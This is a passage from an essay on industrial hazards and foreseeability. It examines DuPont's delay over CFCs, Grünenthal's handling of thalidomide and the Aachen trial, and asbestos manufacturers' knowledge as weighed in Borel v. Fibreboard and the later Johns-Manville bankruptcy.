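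DuPont's decision to cut back research on substitutes is much harder to defend. The research cost little compared with what the firm earned from CFCs, and it would have shortened the phase-out if the theory proved right. DuPont's commercial position also makes its later change of mind look less impressive. A company with advanced research on substitutes could expect to profit from a treaty that forced every competitor to switch, and without regulation few customers would pay more for the new gases. That doesn't make the 1988 decision wrong, and the firm gave up a profitable product sooner than the law required. But the evidence supports blaming DuPont for several years of avoidable delay, and European producers, whose governments resisted strict limits for longer, have no better excuse.

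### The recovery of the ozone layer

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to the 2022 edition, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report will follow at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

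The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of this trend because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the fifth smallest since 1992, according to NASA (2025). The 2026 hole averaged 25 million, the seventh largest in 48 years of observations, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, had prolonged the losses. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes the NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman, who estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. According to the same article, the hole should recover by the 2070s, slightly later than the 2022 assessment projected.

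The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues re-examined that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. At current rates, the emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come in about 2066, so the study must measure it differently from the assessment that gave 2040 for most of the world. Even so, the negotiators made a smaller version of the industry's original mistake by assuming that the gases would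 stay contained.

### Why so few people blame the makers

CFCs have probably killed many more people than the Comet crashes did, but unlike the crash victims, those people cannot be identified. A negligence claim requires an injured person and someone who injured them, and a court could not identify either for the harm from CFCs. The European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years, but a patient cannot show that theirs is one of the extra cases. Even a patient who could would have to choose a defendant from among dozens of producers and hundreds of millions of people who used spray cans.

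This explains the lack of lawsuits better than it explains the lack of anger. Climate change also has a diffuse cause and hard-to-identify victims, yet campaigners and many American cities and states blame oil companies for it, often in court. The more important difference is probably that the ozone problem was largely solved at a cost hardly anyone noticed. Refrigerators and spray cans still worked, and the chemical companies sold the replacements for CFCs. According to IISD, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin concluded that the Protocol "has sheltered humanity from most of the dire consequences" of ozone loss. The US government even gave DuPont the National Medal of Technology for leading the phase-out.

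DuPont received the medal only for what it did after March 1988. If ozone losses at middle latitudes had been much larger by the time anyone measured them, its earlier delay would have looked far worse, even though the company would have known no more than it did. DuPont was therefore treated mildly in large part because it was lucky and because other people acted on the 1974 warning before the company was ready to.

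## Thalidomide and the judgment of Grünenthal

Thalidomide is a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal sold from 1957 to 1961 under the name Contergan. Partner firms sold it in dozens of other countries. Women who took it early in pregnancy gave birth to at least 10,000 children with malformations, about half of them in West Germany, and many of the children died young. The drug also damaged the nerves of thousands of adults. Grünenthal has a much better excuse for the malformations than for the nerve damage. Nobody is known to have predicted the malformations before the drug went on sale, but doctors had been reporting nerve damage to the company for more than two years before it changed the instructions in the packet.

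### From launch to withdrawal

Most sleeping pills of the early 1950s were barbiturates, which are addictive and can kill in overdose, and Grünenthal wanted a safer drug. *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) describes how the company's scientists tested thalidomide. They hung a cage of eight male mice on a spring, measured how much the mice moved, and counted a halving of normal movement as sleep. Fifty times the calming dose of thalidomide was too little to kill half the mice, while less than eight times the calming dose of the barbiturate Luminal was enough. The method was crude, but like the early tests of CFCs it addressed the hazard that everyone knew about. Trials on patients began in spring 1955, but they were too short to reveal slow damage, and nobody searched thoroughly for side effects.

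Contergan went on sale without prescription on 1 October 1957. West Germany had no general medicines law, so each manufacturer decided how to test its own drugs. Grünenthal advertised Contergan as non-toxic and as an aid to natural sleep, and sent recommendations to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists. By the winter of 1960 the drug was earning more than a million marks a month and made up almost half the company's turnover that year.

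Grünenthal received a few reports of nerve damage in 1958 and 1959 and many more in 1960. Some long-term users developed polyneuritis, an inflammation of several nerves that causes pain and numbness and can be permanent. On 14 April 1960 Heinrich Mückter, the company's head of research, wrote in an internal note that reports of side effects were increasing and that doctors and pharmacists wanted Contergan put on prescription. He added that the company must do everything to avoid this, because so much of its income came from over-the-counter sales. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's research paper *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall* (2017), Grünenthal added the side effects to its instructions only in 1961 and applied for prescription status that May.

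By then, doctors were seeing more and more babies with phocomelia, a condition in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. The first child the drug injured was probably the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had given the drug to his pregnant wife. She was born without ears at Christmas 1956, nine months before the launch. A single case like hers could have had many causes. Gless (2013) notes in *Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* that even when Germans began to discuss malformations publicly in 1958, they suspected many different causes, including nuclear tests.

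Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, traced the malformations to Contergan and telephoned Mückter on 15 November 1961. A Sunday newspaper published his suspicion on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, had independently reached the same conclusion. In a letter to *The Lancet* that December, he reported severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5 per cent of babies generally. The withdrawal came too late for many women who were already pregnant, and doctors recorded more than 900 new cases in 1962.

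Grünenthal may have heard about birth defects much earlier. *Thalidomide maker 'ignored birth defects for years'* (Coopes, 2012) reports on affidavits filed in a lawsuit by Lynette Rowe, an Australian woman born without arms or legs. According to the affidavits, doctors warned the company of serious deformities from 1959 on, and as many as ten of its employees had children with birth defects after taking the drug. The lawyer leading the case against the company chose these documents, and no court ruled on what they proved. If the allegations are true, the malformations became foreseeable about two years before Grünenthal withdrew the drug.

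### What 1950s science knew about drugs in pregnancy

Scientists of the 1950s already knew that the placenta doesn't reliably protect a fetus from drugs. Doctors had seen newborns affected by sedatives their mothers took during labour. In 1941 the Australian eye surgeon Norman Gregg had linked rubella in early pregnancy to cataracts in babies. In the early 1950s doctors reported malformations after women took aminopterin, a cancer drug, to induce abortion. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) also describes an emerging consensus that some synthetic sex hormones could masculinise female fetuses.

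A well-informed manufacturer in 1957 could therefore have known that some drugs cause birth defects. It had little reason to suspect a mild sedative, since aminopterin is a poison that stops cells dividing and hormones direct the growth of sexual organs. The subject was also unfashionable in West Germany, where, according to Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, postwar governments favoured industrial research and many experts still explained disability by heredity. This helps explain why Grünenthal's scientists didn't think about birth defects, but it's a weak excuse for a company that exported its drugs and had access to foreign journals.

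Manufacturers did not usually test drugs on pregnant animals, and no German law required it. But toxicologists already knew how to dose breeding rats and examine their litters, and a few large firms did so for some new drugs. The best-known example is the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche with its tranquilliser Librium, which went on sale in 1960. Ruthenberg's claim that nobody asked for such tests at the time is therefore too strong. According to the Australian affidavits, Grünenthal never gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before selling it.

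Grünenthal answered Rowe's claim by saying that it had acted consistently with the scientific knowledge and the industry's testing standards of the 1950s. Its argument about industry standards is the stronger one, because most of its competitors would have done no more. Its argument about scientific knowledge is weaker because scientists already had a test for this kind of harm.

The company's advertising further weakens its excuse. One of the studies behind the campaign was of breastfeeding women, not pregnant women. Distillers, the British distributor, nevertheless assured doctors that pregnant women could take the drug in complete safety. According to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), doctors received free samples to hand out for morning sickness, which is common in the weeks when the drug does its damage. A manufacturer that has never studied a drug in pregnancy can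 fairly say that it doesn't know the effects, but it should not then promise that the drug is safe.

### Whether an animal test would have shown the effect

An animal test could easily have missed the malformations. Mice, the usual laboratory animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and monkeys, and Vargesson writes that scientists still don't know why. In humans, the drug harms the embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. To find the effect, a scientist would have had to give a susceptible species a large enough dose during the equivalent days of pregnancy, then examine the young carefully. Ruthenberg argues that nobody would have known which animal to choose. He regards the malformations as a genuine accident and compares them with the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer.

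Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009), in *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, argue more broadly against relying on animal tests. They judge a test by its positive predictive value (the share of its positive results that are correct) and its negative predictive value (the share of its negative results that are correct). They want both to be at least 0.95 for a test to be useful in medical practice, and they argue that animal tests fall far short. A firm that had tested thalidomide only on pregnant mice might have got a false negative and advertised the drug even more confidently. They also quote the opposite view, from a 2007 toxicology textbook, that the testing procedures in use in the United States at the time would have identified the hazard.

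Events after the withdrawal give the textbook some support. By April 1962 George Somers, a pharmacologist at Distillers, had produced similar malformations in the young of New Zealand white rabbits. He knew what to look for, so his quick success doesn't show that a routine test in 1956 would have worked. But even rats can lose fetuses at high doses of thalidomide, though they rarely develop the typical limb defects, and a careful scientist would have wanted to know why the litters were small.

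Shanks and his colleagues set a reasonable standard for declaring a drug safe, but a manufacturer needs much less evidence to keep a sleeping pill away from pregnant women. A bad test result in any one species would have justified this, since the women would have lost only a convenience. The judges in the second Wagon Mound case reasoned the same way. Grünenthal was therefore at fault for recommending the drug so widely without a test, although it's uncertain whether a test would have prevented the disaster.

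### Frances Kelsey's refusal

The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States as Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She found the evidence unsatisfactory, partly because the drug affected animals and people so differently. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients, and by May she was also asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had studied drugs in pregnancy herself, helping to show in the 1940s that rabbit fetuses could not break down quinine as adult rabbits do. She kept postponing approval despite heavy pressure from the company, which withdrew its application in March 1962.

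Ruthenberg calls the outcome lucky, because Kelsey could not have known that thalidomide would deform children. She didn't predict missing arms, but she did suspect that a drug which injured adults' nerves might also injure a fetus, and she had less evidence of the nerve damage than Grünenthal did. Her suspicion meets the standard of the Edinburgh lamp case, since "injury to the unborn child" is a sensible description of the kind of harm. A careful person could therefore foresee it by the spring of 1961, though this is little evidence of what Grünenthal should have known at the launch in 1957. Like the FDA, East Germany didn't approve the drug, and DW reports that thalidomide babies were virtually non-existent there.

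Richardson-Merrell had meanwhile supplied thalidomide to American doctors, who could legally try it on patients without telling them. One of them, the Cincinnati obstetrician Ray Nulsen, published an article that the company's medical director had written. It covered the drug's use for sleeplessness in late pregnancy, when it doesn't cause malformations. Nulsen must also have given the drug to women earlier in pregnancy, because he delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had the typical malformations. Ruthenberg quotes a team of *Sunday Times* journalists who observed that a genuine trial might have made Nulsen and the company the first to discover the effect. Nulsen and the company could have done so without animal tests, by keeping an honest record of who had taken the drug and when.

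### The Aachen trial

German authorities investigated for over six years. In March 1967 prosecutors charged nine directors and technicians of Grünenthal with negligent killing, deliberate and negligent bodily harm, and breaking the drug laws, according to NZPA-Reuter's *THALIDOMIDE TRIAL*. The trial opened on 27 May 1968 in Alsdorf, near Aachen, with seven defendants.

The prosecution first had to prove that thalidomide caused the injuries. Time reported that Lenz showed the court a graph on which cases of phocomelia rose in parallel with sales of the drug, with a lag of about eight months. He had considered and rejected X-rays, radioactive fallout and attempted abortions as other explanations. The defence replied that statistics could never prove a cause, and that nobody could connect the drug with a child's malformation without knowing how it worked in the body. Lenz pointed to experiments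 on monkeys and said that the lawyers were demanding "a kind of scientific perfectionism that is not applicable to medicine".

The defence demanded even stronger proof than DuPont, which had in effect insisted on a measured loss of ozone. Gless dates the first account of the chemical chain of causes to 2010, so a company that waited for it before withdrawing thalidomide would have sold the drug to pregnant women for half a century.

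On 18 December 1970 the Aachen regional court discontinued the case without a verdict. It considered the defendants' guilt slight, as BRF notes, and saw no public interest in continuing. Some later accounts wrongly treat this as an acquittal. The court accepted that thalidomide had caused the nerve damage and the malformations, and its closing decision set out at length what a drug maker must do when doctors report side effects.

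The judges excused the company's conduct before the launch. Even if it had tested Contergan inadequately, they reasoned, a proper and conscientious pharmacological test would not necessarily have revealed the polyneuritis.

The court was much stricter about Grünenthal's conduct after the first reports. It described a *Schwebezustand*, a period of suspense when people suspect a drug of causing harm but science has not yet confirmed it. The judges gave several reasons why the manufacturer should bear the risk during this period. Every drug has harmful side effects, so anyone who sells one creates a source of danger and has a duty to prevent injuries from it. Users' interest in their health outweighs the maker's interest in unrestricted sales. And users who haven't heard of the suspicion can't protect themselves.

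The court therefore concluded that a maker must act whenever the protection of users requires it, and that even a slight suspicion is generally enough. The judges found that Grünenthal had told doctors and users about the suspected polyneuritis too late, and that the information it gave them was inadequate in form and content. They also criticised the health authorities for hesitating, since some German states still saw no need for a prescription requirement after others had introduced one. They considered the medical profession's drug commission incomprehensibly timid, though Grünenthal may not have fully informed it.

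This rule has the merit of depending little on hindsight. Gless, a criminal-law scholar, explains that the state may punish someone only for foreseeable and avoidable harm, and she reports the worry that hindsight bias will distort a court's view of what a careful maker should have known. The Aachen court had less need to guess about this, because it could look at the reports Grünenthal had received and how the company responded. The rule's drawback is that doctors report suspicions about many harmless drugs, and a company that withdrew a product after every report would deprive patients of useful medicines. A prompt warning usually avoids this problem, and the court's main complaint was that Grünenthal had not given one.

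The finding about late warnings concerns only nerve damage. The Bundestag paper treats it as also settling the blame for the children's injuries, but the passages it quotes do not go that far. The trial ended without a verdict on whether anyone at Grünenthal should have foreseen the malformations. An English court applying the first Wagon Mound decision could also have had difficulty extending blame from the nerve damage to the malformations, because nerve damage in adults and malformations in babies are arguably different kinds of harm.

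The moral connection is closer than the legal one. If Grünenthal had warned openly about nerve damage in 1960, fewer doctors would have recommended Contergan for sleeplessness or morning sickness, and fewer pregnant women would have taken it. Requiring a prescription might have helped less, since Sweden required one from the start and thalidomide still injured more than 100 children there.

Ruthenberg suggests that the mothers share some responsibility because sleeplessness and nausea in early pregnancy aren't illnesses and women could have done without pills. This is unfair to women who had been told the drug was harmless, and the court's point about uninformed users rebuts it.

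### Settlements and an apology

In April 1970, eight months before the trial ended, Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks to the injured children. A government bill proposed adding another 100 million and putting the money into a public foundation (Deutscher Bundestag, 1970). The resulting law of December 1971 gave the children a right to payments from the foundation but extinguished any claims they had against the company, its owners, managers and employees. Germany's highest civil court upheld the law in 1975 and its constitutional court in 1976, but neither discussed who was to blame. Grünenthal has made its payments without accepting any legal obligation.

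The arrangement gave the families certainty. Without it, they would have had to prove negligence in lawsuits that might have lasted for years. But it also meant that no German civil court would ever decide whether Grünenthal should have foreseen the malformations.

British families made a similar bargain with Distillers. In 1968 the first group dropped their allegations of negligence and accepted 40 per cent of the damages they might have won in court, which shows how much their lawyers doubted the case. After a campaign by the *Sunday Times*, Distillers agreed in 1973 to provide about £20 million for a trust to support the children. Distillers' successor, Diageo, settled with Rowe in Australia in July 2012, and the following year it agreed to pay A$89 million to more than 100 other claimants there and in New Zealand.

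In November 2013, a Spanish court ordered Grünenthal to pay victims 20,000 euros for each percentage point of disability. The company's lawyers had argued that the claims were too late, according to Medical Xpress' *Spain court hears case against German maker of Thalidomide* (2013). The appeal court agreed eleven months later and cancelled the award, as Medical Xpress' *German thalidomide maker wins appeal in Spain compensation case* (2014) reports. Because that decision was based on the delay, it doesn't show whether Grünenthal had been careful.

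Grünenthal first apologised in 2012, when its chief executive, Harald Stock, unveiled a statue of a child born without limbs. He asked for forgiveness because the company had not reached out to the victims for nearly fifty years, and asked them to regard the silence "as a sign of the shock that your fate caused in us" (quoted in Scientific American's *From the Holocaust to Thalidomide*). He did not apologise for how the company had tested or sold the drug. Many victims were unimpressed because they wanted money for their care.

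### New rules for testing drugs

The US Congress changed American drug law in October 1962, while thalidomide was still in the news. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and doctors generally had to obtain patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs. The FDA also had to approve a drug before it went on sale, whereas under the old law an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law by objecting repeatedly. Britain set up a committee to review new drugs in 1963. West Germany introduced full approval in a 1976 law. Thalidomide also had an early influence on product liability through this law, which made drug companies strictly liable for injuries.

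Since 1975 the European Community has required tests for birth defects in at least two species of mammal, rabbits and either rats or mice. Ruthenberg objects that the rule is tailored to thalidomide and that the next dangerous drug may harm neither species. He is right that no choice of animals can guarantee safety, but a second species still helps. If tests in each species independently missed a third of harmful drugs, testing both would miss only a ninth. The actual benefit is smaller, because a drug that is harmless to one mammal is more likely to be harmless to another. Vargesson notes that no disaster like thalidomide has happened since, though testing is only part of the reason, because doctors and pregnant women have also become more cautious about drugs.

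The Aachen rule had less effect. In 1967 a British paediatrician warned that hormone pregnancy tests might cause spina bifida, a severe defect of the spine. The evidence was disputed, so the warning was the kind of unproven suspicion the court had described. Sweden banned the tests in 1972 and Norway in 1973, but the West German company Schering kept its version, Duogynon, on the home market until 1981. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn found correspondence in Schering's archive that suggests a policy of responding only to pressure from health authorities, regardless of the scientific evidence. The authorities applied little pressure, and the German Medical Association had said after the trial that it would not check what companies reported about the side effects of their own drugs.

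## Asbestos and what manufacturers should have known

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into long, flexible fibres resistant to heat and acid. Manufacturers spun the fibres into fireproof cloth and put them into pipe insulation, brake linings and cement sheets. Inhaled fibres scar the lungs and cause cancer, usually decades later. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898. In the early 1970s American manufacturers were still arguing in court that, before about 1968, nobody could have foreseen the danger to the men who installed their insulation. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1973, relying mostly on medical research that the manufacturers could have read. Company letters that surfaced a few years later showed that some executives had known about the lung disease since the 1930s.

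### Diseases that take decades to appear

Asbestosis is scarring of the lungs caused by inhaled asbestos fibres. The body cannot clear all the fibres, and scar tissue grows between the air sacs where they lodge. The scarring can spread for years after a worker has left the trade. Healthy lungs have much spare capacity, so he notices nothing until the scars have used it up, usually ten to twenty-five years or more after he first breathed the dust. He then becomes short of breath on exertion and eventually at rest.

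Mesothelioma is a cancer of the thin lining around the lungs or abdomen. It usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, and fairly small amounts of asbestos can cause it. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, especially in smokers.

Because of these delays, a healthy workforce is poor evidence of safety. A factory that opened in 1920 could have X-rayed every worker in 1924 and found nothing wrong. Kazan-Allen, in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the common error of treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

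### The medical record from 1898 to 1965

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. The European Environment Agency counts this as the first clear and credible warning. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died with badly scarred lungs.

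Other early evidence was more reassuring. A factory department survey in 1910 and 1911 found no serious hazard, and animal experiments in 1912 produced only mild scarring. *Too Little Too Late*, a history of the British regulations, notes that researchers concentrated on dusts containing free silica, which causes the miners' disease silicosis. The silica in asbestos is instead chemically bound to metals. American insurers, however, began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after 1918, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (2017).

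In February 1928, British inspectors learned of an asbestos worker in hospital with severe lung scarring but no tuberculosis, a disease that had made the cause unclear in an earlier case. The Home Office ordered an inquiry by a doctor and an engineer. *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) found definite scarring in 95 of 363 workers who had breathed almost pure asbestos dust and had not worked in other dusty trades.

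| Years employed | Workers examined | With scarring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether and Price had deliberately examined many long-serving workers, and estimated that the rate of scarring across these parts of the industry was a little under one in eight. But almost everyone they examined was at work at the time, so they missed people who had already become too ill to continue. Scarring depended on the amount of dust as well as the length of exposure. Among workers with five to nine years' service, 2 of 40 spinners had scarring, compared with 31 of 92 workers in dustier jobs. Merewether and Price concluded that removing the dust would almost eliminate the disease.

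Britain introduced dust controls and medical examinations for asbestos factories in 1931. American manufacturers could easily have read Merewether's findings because, as Ozonoff points out, he also published them in an American industrial medical journal. Ozonoff adds that, according to the British report, a significant hazard could be expected wherever work raised asbestos dust, including in shipbuilding and insulation. American doctors reported asbestosis in insulation workers as early as 1934.

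The evidence on cancer came later. Doctors described lung cancer in a patient with asbestosis in 1935. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 lung cancer deaths among long-serving workers at one factory, where he would have expected about one. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and his colleagues linked mesothelioma to asbestos in South Africa, where some of the patients had lived near the mines but not worked in them.

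In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, and his colleagues reported that 45 of 632 insulation workers had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when about seven such deaths would have been expected. The next year they published a study of a union with 1,522 members. Almost half the men they examined had signs of asbestosis, as did more than 90% of those with over forty years in the trade.

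The harms of asbestos became foreseeable at different times. Anyone who followed the research knew by 1930 that asbestos scarred factory workers' lungs, but not until about 1960 that it caused mesothelioma.

### Borel v. Fibreboard

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969. He said he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. In his early years nobody gave him a respirator, and he found the ones supplied later unbearable in hot weather. A biopsy in January 1969 showed asbestosis. The following year surgeons removed his right lung, and doctors diagnosed mesothelioma. He had sued eleven manufacturers by then, but he died before the trial, and his widow took over the claim.

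Six manufacturers remained by the time of the verdict. The jury found four of them negligent but none grossly negligent. It also found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, which at the time defeated a negligence claim in Texas. But it held all six strictly liable, and ordinary carelessness by the victim was no defence to strict liability. The jury set the damages at $79,436.24, including what four other manufacturers had already paid to settle.

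Strict liability works differently for a failure to warn, because nobody can warn of a danger that nobody could discover. In the appeal judgment in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Wisdom (1973) held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it could reasonably foresee. The claim had succeeded without proof of negligence, but it therefore still depended on what the manufacturers should have known.

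Judge Wisdom set a demanding standard for what manufacturers should have known. A manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge and skill in its field. It must keep up with scientific research, and the court will presume it knows the findings. It must also test its own product rather than wait for others to warn of a danger, and the greater the possible danger, the more testing it must do.

This rule is much stricter than the standard of good practice that Lord Cohen applied to the Comet. The insulation makers might have met Cohen's standard, since the evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how its product affected the workers who used it. According to Widener Law, the concern behind the stricter rule is that a defence based on industry standards would encourage a whole industry to neglect research.

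The manufacturers argued that the danger to insulators was unforeseeable until about 1968, and that Borel must have contracted asbestosis long before then. Wisdom answered that asbestosis is cumulative, so the dust Borel breathed in 1968 could have made his condition worse. More importantly, there was ample evidence that experts had recognised the danger of inhaling asbestos by the 1930s. The manufacturers' own expert witness, Dr Clark Cooper, agreed that this had been common knowledge. The manufacturers also argued that the danger was obvious to the workers. Wisdom called this argument disingenuous, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that an expert could not have foreseen the danger.

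He accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to sell despite the risk, but an insulator had "a right to decide whether to expose himself to the risk" and could not make that decision without a warning. From 1964, Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, had printed a caution on its packages, but it warned only that inhaling too much asbestos over a long period might be harmful. In its opinion on the manufacturers' request for a rehearing, the court held that such labels gave no idea that the dust could kill. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1974 (Tulane Law School, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp*).

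The judgment has two weaknesses as a finding about history. Wisdom described the danger broadly, as inhaling asbestos dust, and did not ask when anyone could have foreseen mesothelioma in particular. This is defensible, because asbestosis alone disabled Borel and was reason enough to warn him. The court also decided only that the jury was entitled to find the danger foreseeable. A trial judge later tried to treat the matter as settled for other plaintiffs, but the Fifth Circuit reversed him in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982), partly because the *Borel* verdict did not fix a date when the duty to warn began. Judge Goldberg had already held that *Borel* did not make every asbestos product unreasonably dangerous as a matter of law. Each new jury could therefore decide for itself, from the evidence, what the manufacturers should have known.

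### What the companies knew

The Borel jury judged the manufacturers mainly on published research. It never saw the papers of Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, which plaintiffs' lawyers obtained in 1977. Common Dreams (2024) reprints a 1978 news report about the papers. In 1935 an editor at the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Simpson for permission to publish an article on asbestosis. She reminded him that he had always asked the magazine to print nothing on the subject "for certain obvious reasons", and that it had complied. Simpson then wrote to Vandiver Brown, a Johns-Manville lawyer, that "the less said about asbestos the better off" they were. Brown agreed that asbestosis should receive as little publicity as possible.

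Johns-Manville had another reason to know that asbestos was harmful, because in 1933 its board approved a settlement with eleven sick factory workers. *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, a transcript from the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, says the workers shared $30,000 and their lawyer had to give up asbestos cases. The podcast is biased against the industry, as its title shows, but the company's board minutes also record the settlement and the lawyer's promise not to bring new cases against the company.

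The letters prove that senior people at two companies knew about asbestosis in 1935 and wanted to keep it quiet. They are weaker evidence that these people knew of the danger to insulators, because the medical findings of the time mostly concerned factory workers. Doctors could read the British research in medical journals, but insulators and the contractors who employed them were unlikely to, so the lack of coverage in the trade press made a manufacturer's warning more important.

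The companies also controlled some of the research. In 1936 several of them began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Under the agreement, the companies owned the results and would decide whether and how to publish them. By 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, had found lung tumours in nine of eleven mice that had breathed asbestos for a long time. He considered the result only suggestive because the experiment lacked proper controls, and he tried unsuccessfully to get public money to repeat it.

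Gardner died in 1946, and his successor sent the companies a draft report two years later. An executive at Keasbey & Mattison, another asbestos manufacturer, wrote a confidential letter thanking Brown for the draft and his comments on it, and accepting an invitation to lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom (Keasbey & Mattison, 1948). The companies agreed to remove the references to cancer, and the version published in 1951 did not mention the tumours.

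*Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* (2021) argues that the industry's manipulation delayed knowledge of the link with cancer. That is plausible, though it is hard to tell how long the delay was. A test on eleven mice would not have settled the question, and *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* notes that a growing number of other studies found the link from the 1940s onwards. The removal of the test result matters more for judging the companies. They had paid for the test, seen a worrying result and kept it from the people at risk, so they could not fairly rely on a gap in the published science that they had helped to create.

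### The manufacturers' best arguments

The manufacturers reasonably distinguished factory workers from insulators. Merewether and Price had excluded people who breathed mixed dusts, in which asbestos was commonly no more than a fifth. Insulators often worked with such mixtures, and some worked outdoors, so nobody could estimate their risk from the British table. Some early research also made asbestosis look less serious than it was. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* re-examines a 1932 survey that found dust disease in 29 per cent of workers. The people who ran the survey apparently thought asbestosis was milder than silicosis. Even so, the company was advised to warn its workers against excessive exposure.

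The strongest evidence for the defence came from the Second World War. Fires aboard ships had persuaded the US Navy to remove combustible materials, as Fleischer and Drinker (1946) explain in their study of shipyard insulators. They and their colleagues found only three cases of asbestosis among 1,074 workers and called the work relatively safe. A manufacturer could point out that these were respected scientists and that nobody had done a larger survey of the trade.

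But 95 per cent of the men had done the job for less than ten years, and all three cases were in men who had done it for more than twenty. Fleischer and Drinker warned that steady work in heavy dust would have caused much more disease, and they recommended ventilation and respirators. An expert who knew the 1930 report should have seen that the survey was done too early for most of the disease to appear.

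Manufacturers could also cite an official-looking safety limit. In 1947 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a body of public health specialists, recommended no more than five million dust particles per cubic foot of air. It lowered the limit to two million in 1968. A company that had kept exposure below the limit would have had a good defence, even though the limit proved too high. The manufacturers in Borel did not measure whether insulators' exposure exceeded the limit, and did not tell the insulators that it existed.

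Wartime demand excuses some of the exposure. The navy needed ships quickly and might have accepted the risk even with a full warning. But labels and respirators would hardly have slowed construction, and Borel kept breathing the dust for more than twenty years after the war. In 1940, a manufacturer that kept up with the research had good reason to think that some insulators would fall ill, though nobody could have said how many.

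### The Johns-Manville bankruptcy

Insulators elsewhere soon won similar cases. In 1975 Judge Webster and his colleagues upheld a $200,000 award to John Karjala, who had begun installing asbestos insulation in 1948. By August 1982 Johns-Manville faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. It filed for bankruptcy that month, although it was still solvent, with a net worth of over a billion dollars. *Manville Bankruptcy Product Liability Law* (AEI Journal on Government and Society, 1982) traces the bankruptcy to the Borel decision.

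The bankruptcy court approved a plan to move all present and future claims to a trust, which received cash, insurance money and a large share of the company's stock. Johns-Manville could then continue operating without further asbestos lawsuits. The trust opened in 1988 and at first paid claims in full, but it ran short of money within two years. After a reorganisation in 1995 it paid 10 per cent of a claim's assessed value, and in 2001 it cut this to 5 per cent, so someone who fell ill late could receive a twentieth of what an earlier claimant had received for the same disease.

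Dozens of other companies also went bankrupt. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had made claims by the end of 2002, and that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. Claimants kept about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to lawyers and other costs.

Kazan-Allen cites a forecast of 500,000 deaths by 2029 in six western European countries, and a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. The main dangers were known by 1965, so the Dutch estimate does not depend on anyone having predicted them in 1930.

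### What liability achieved and whom it missed

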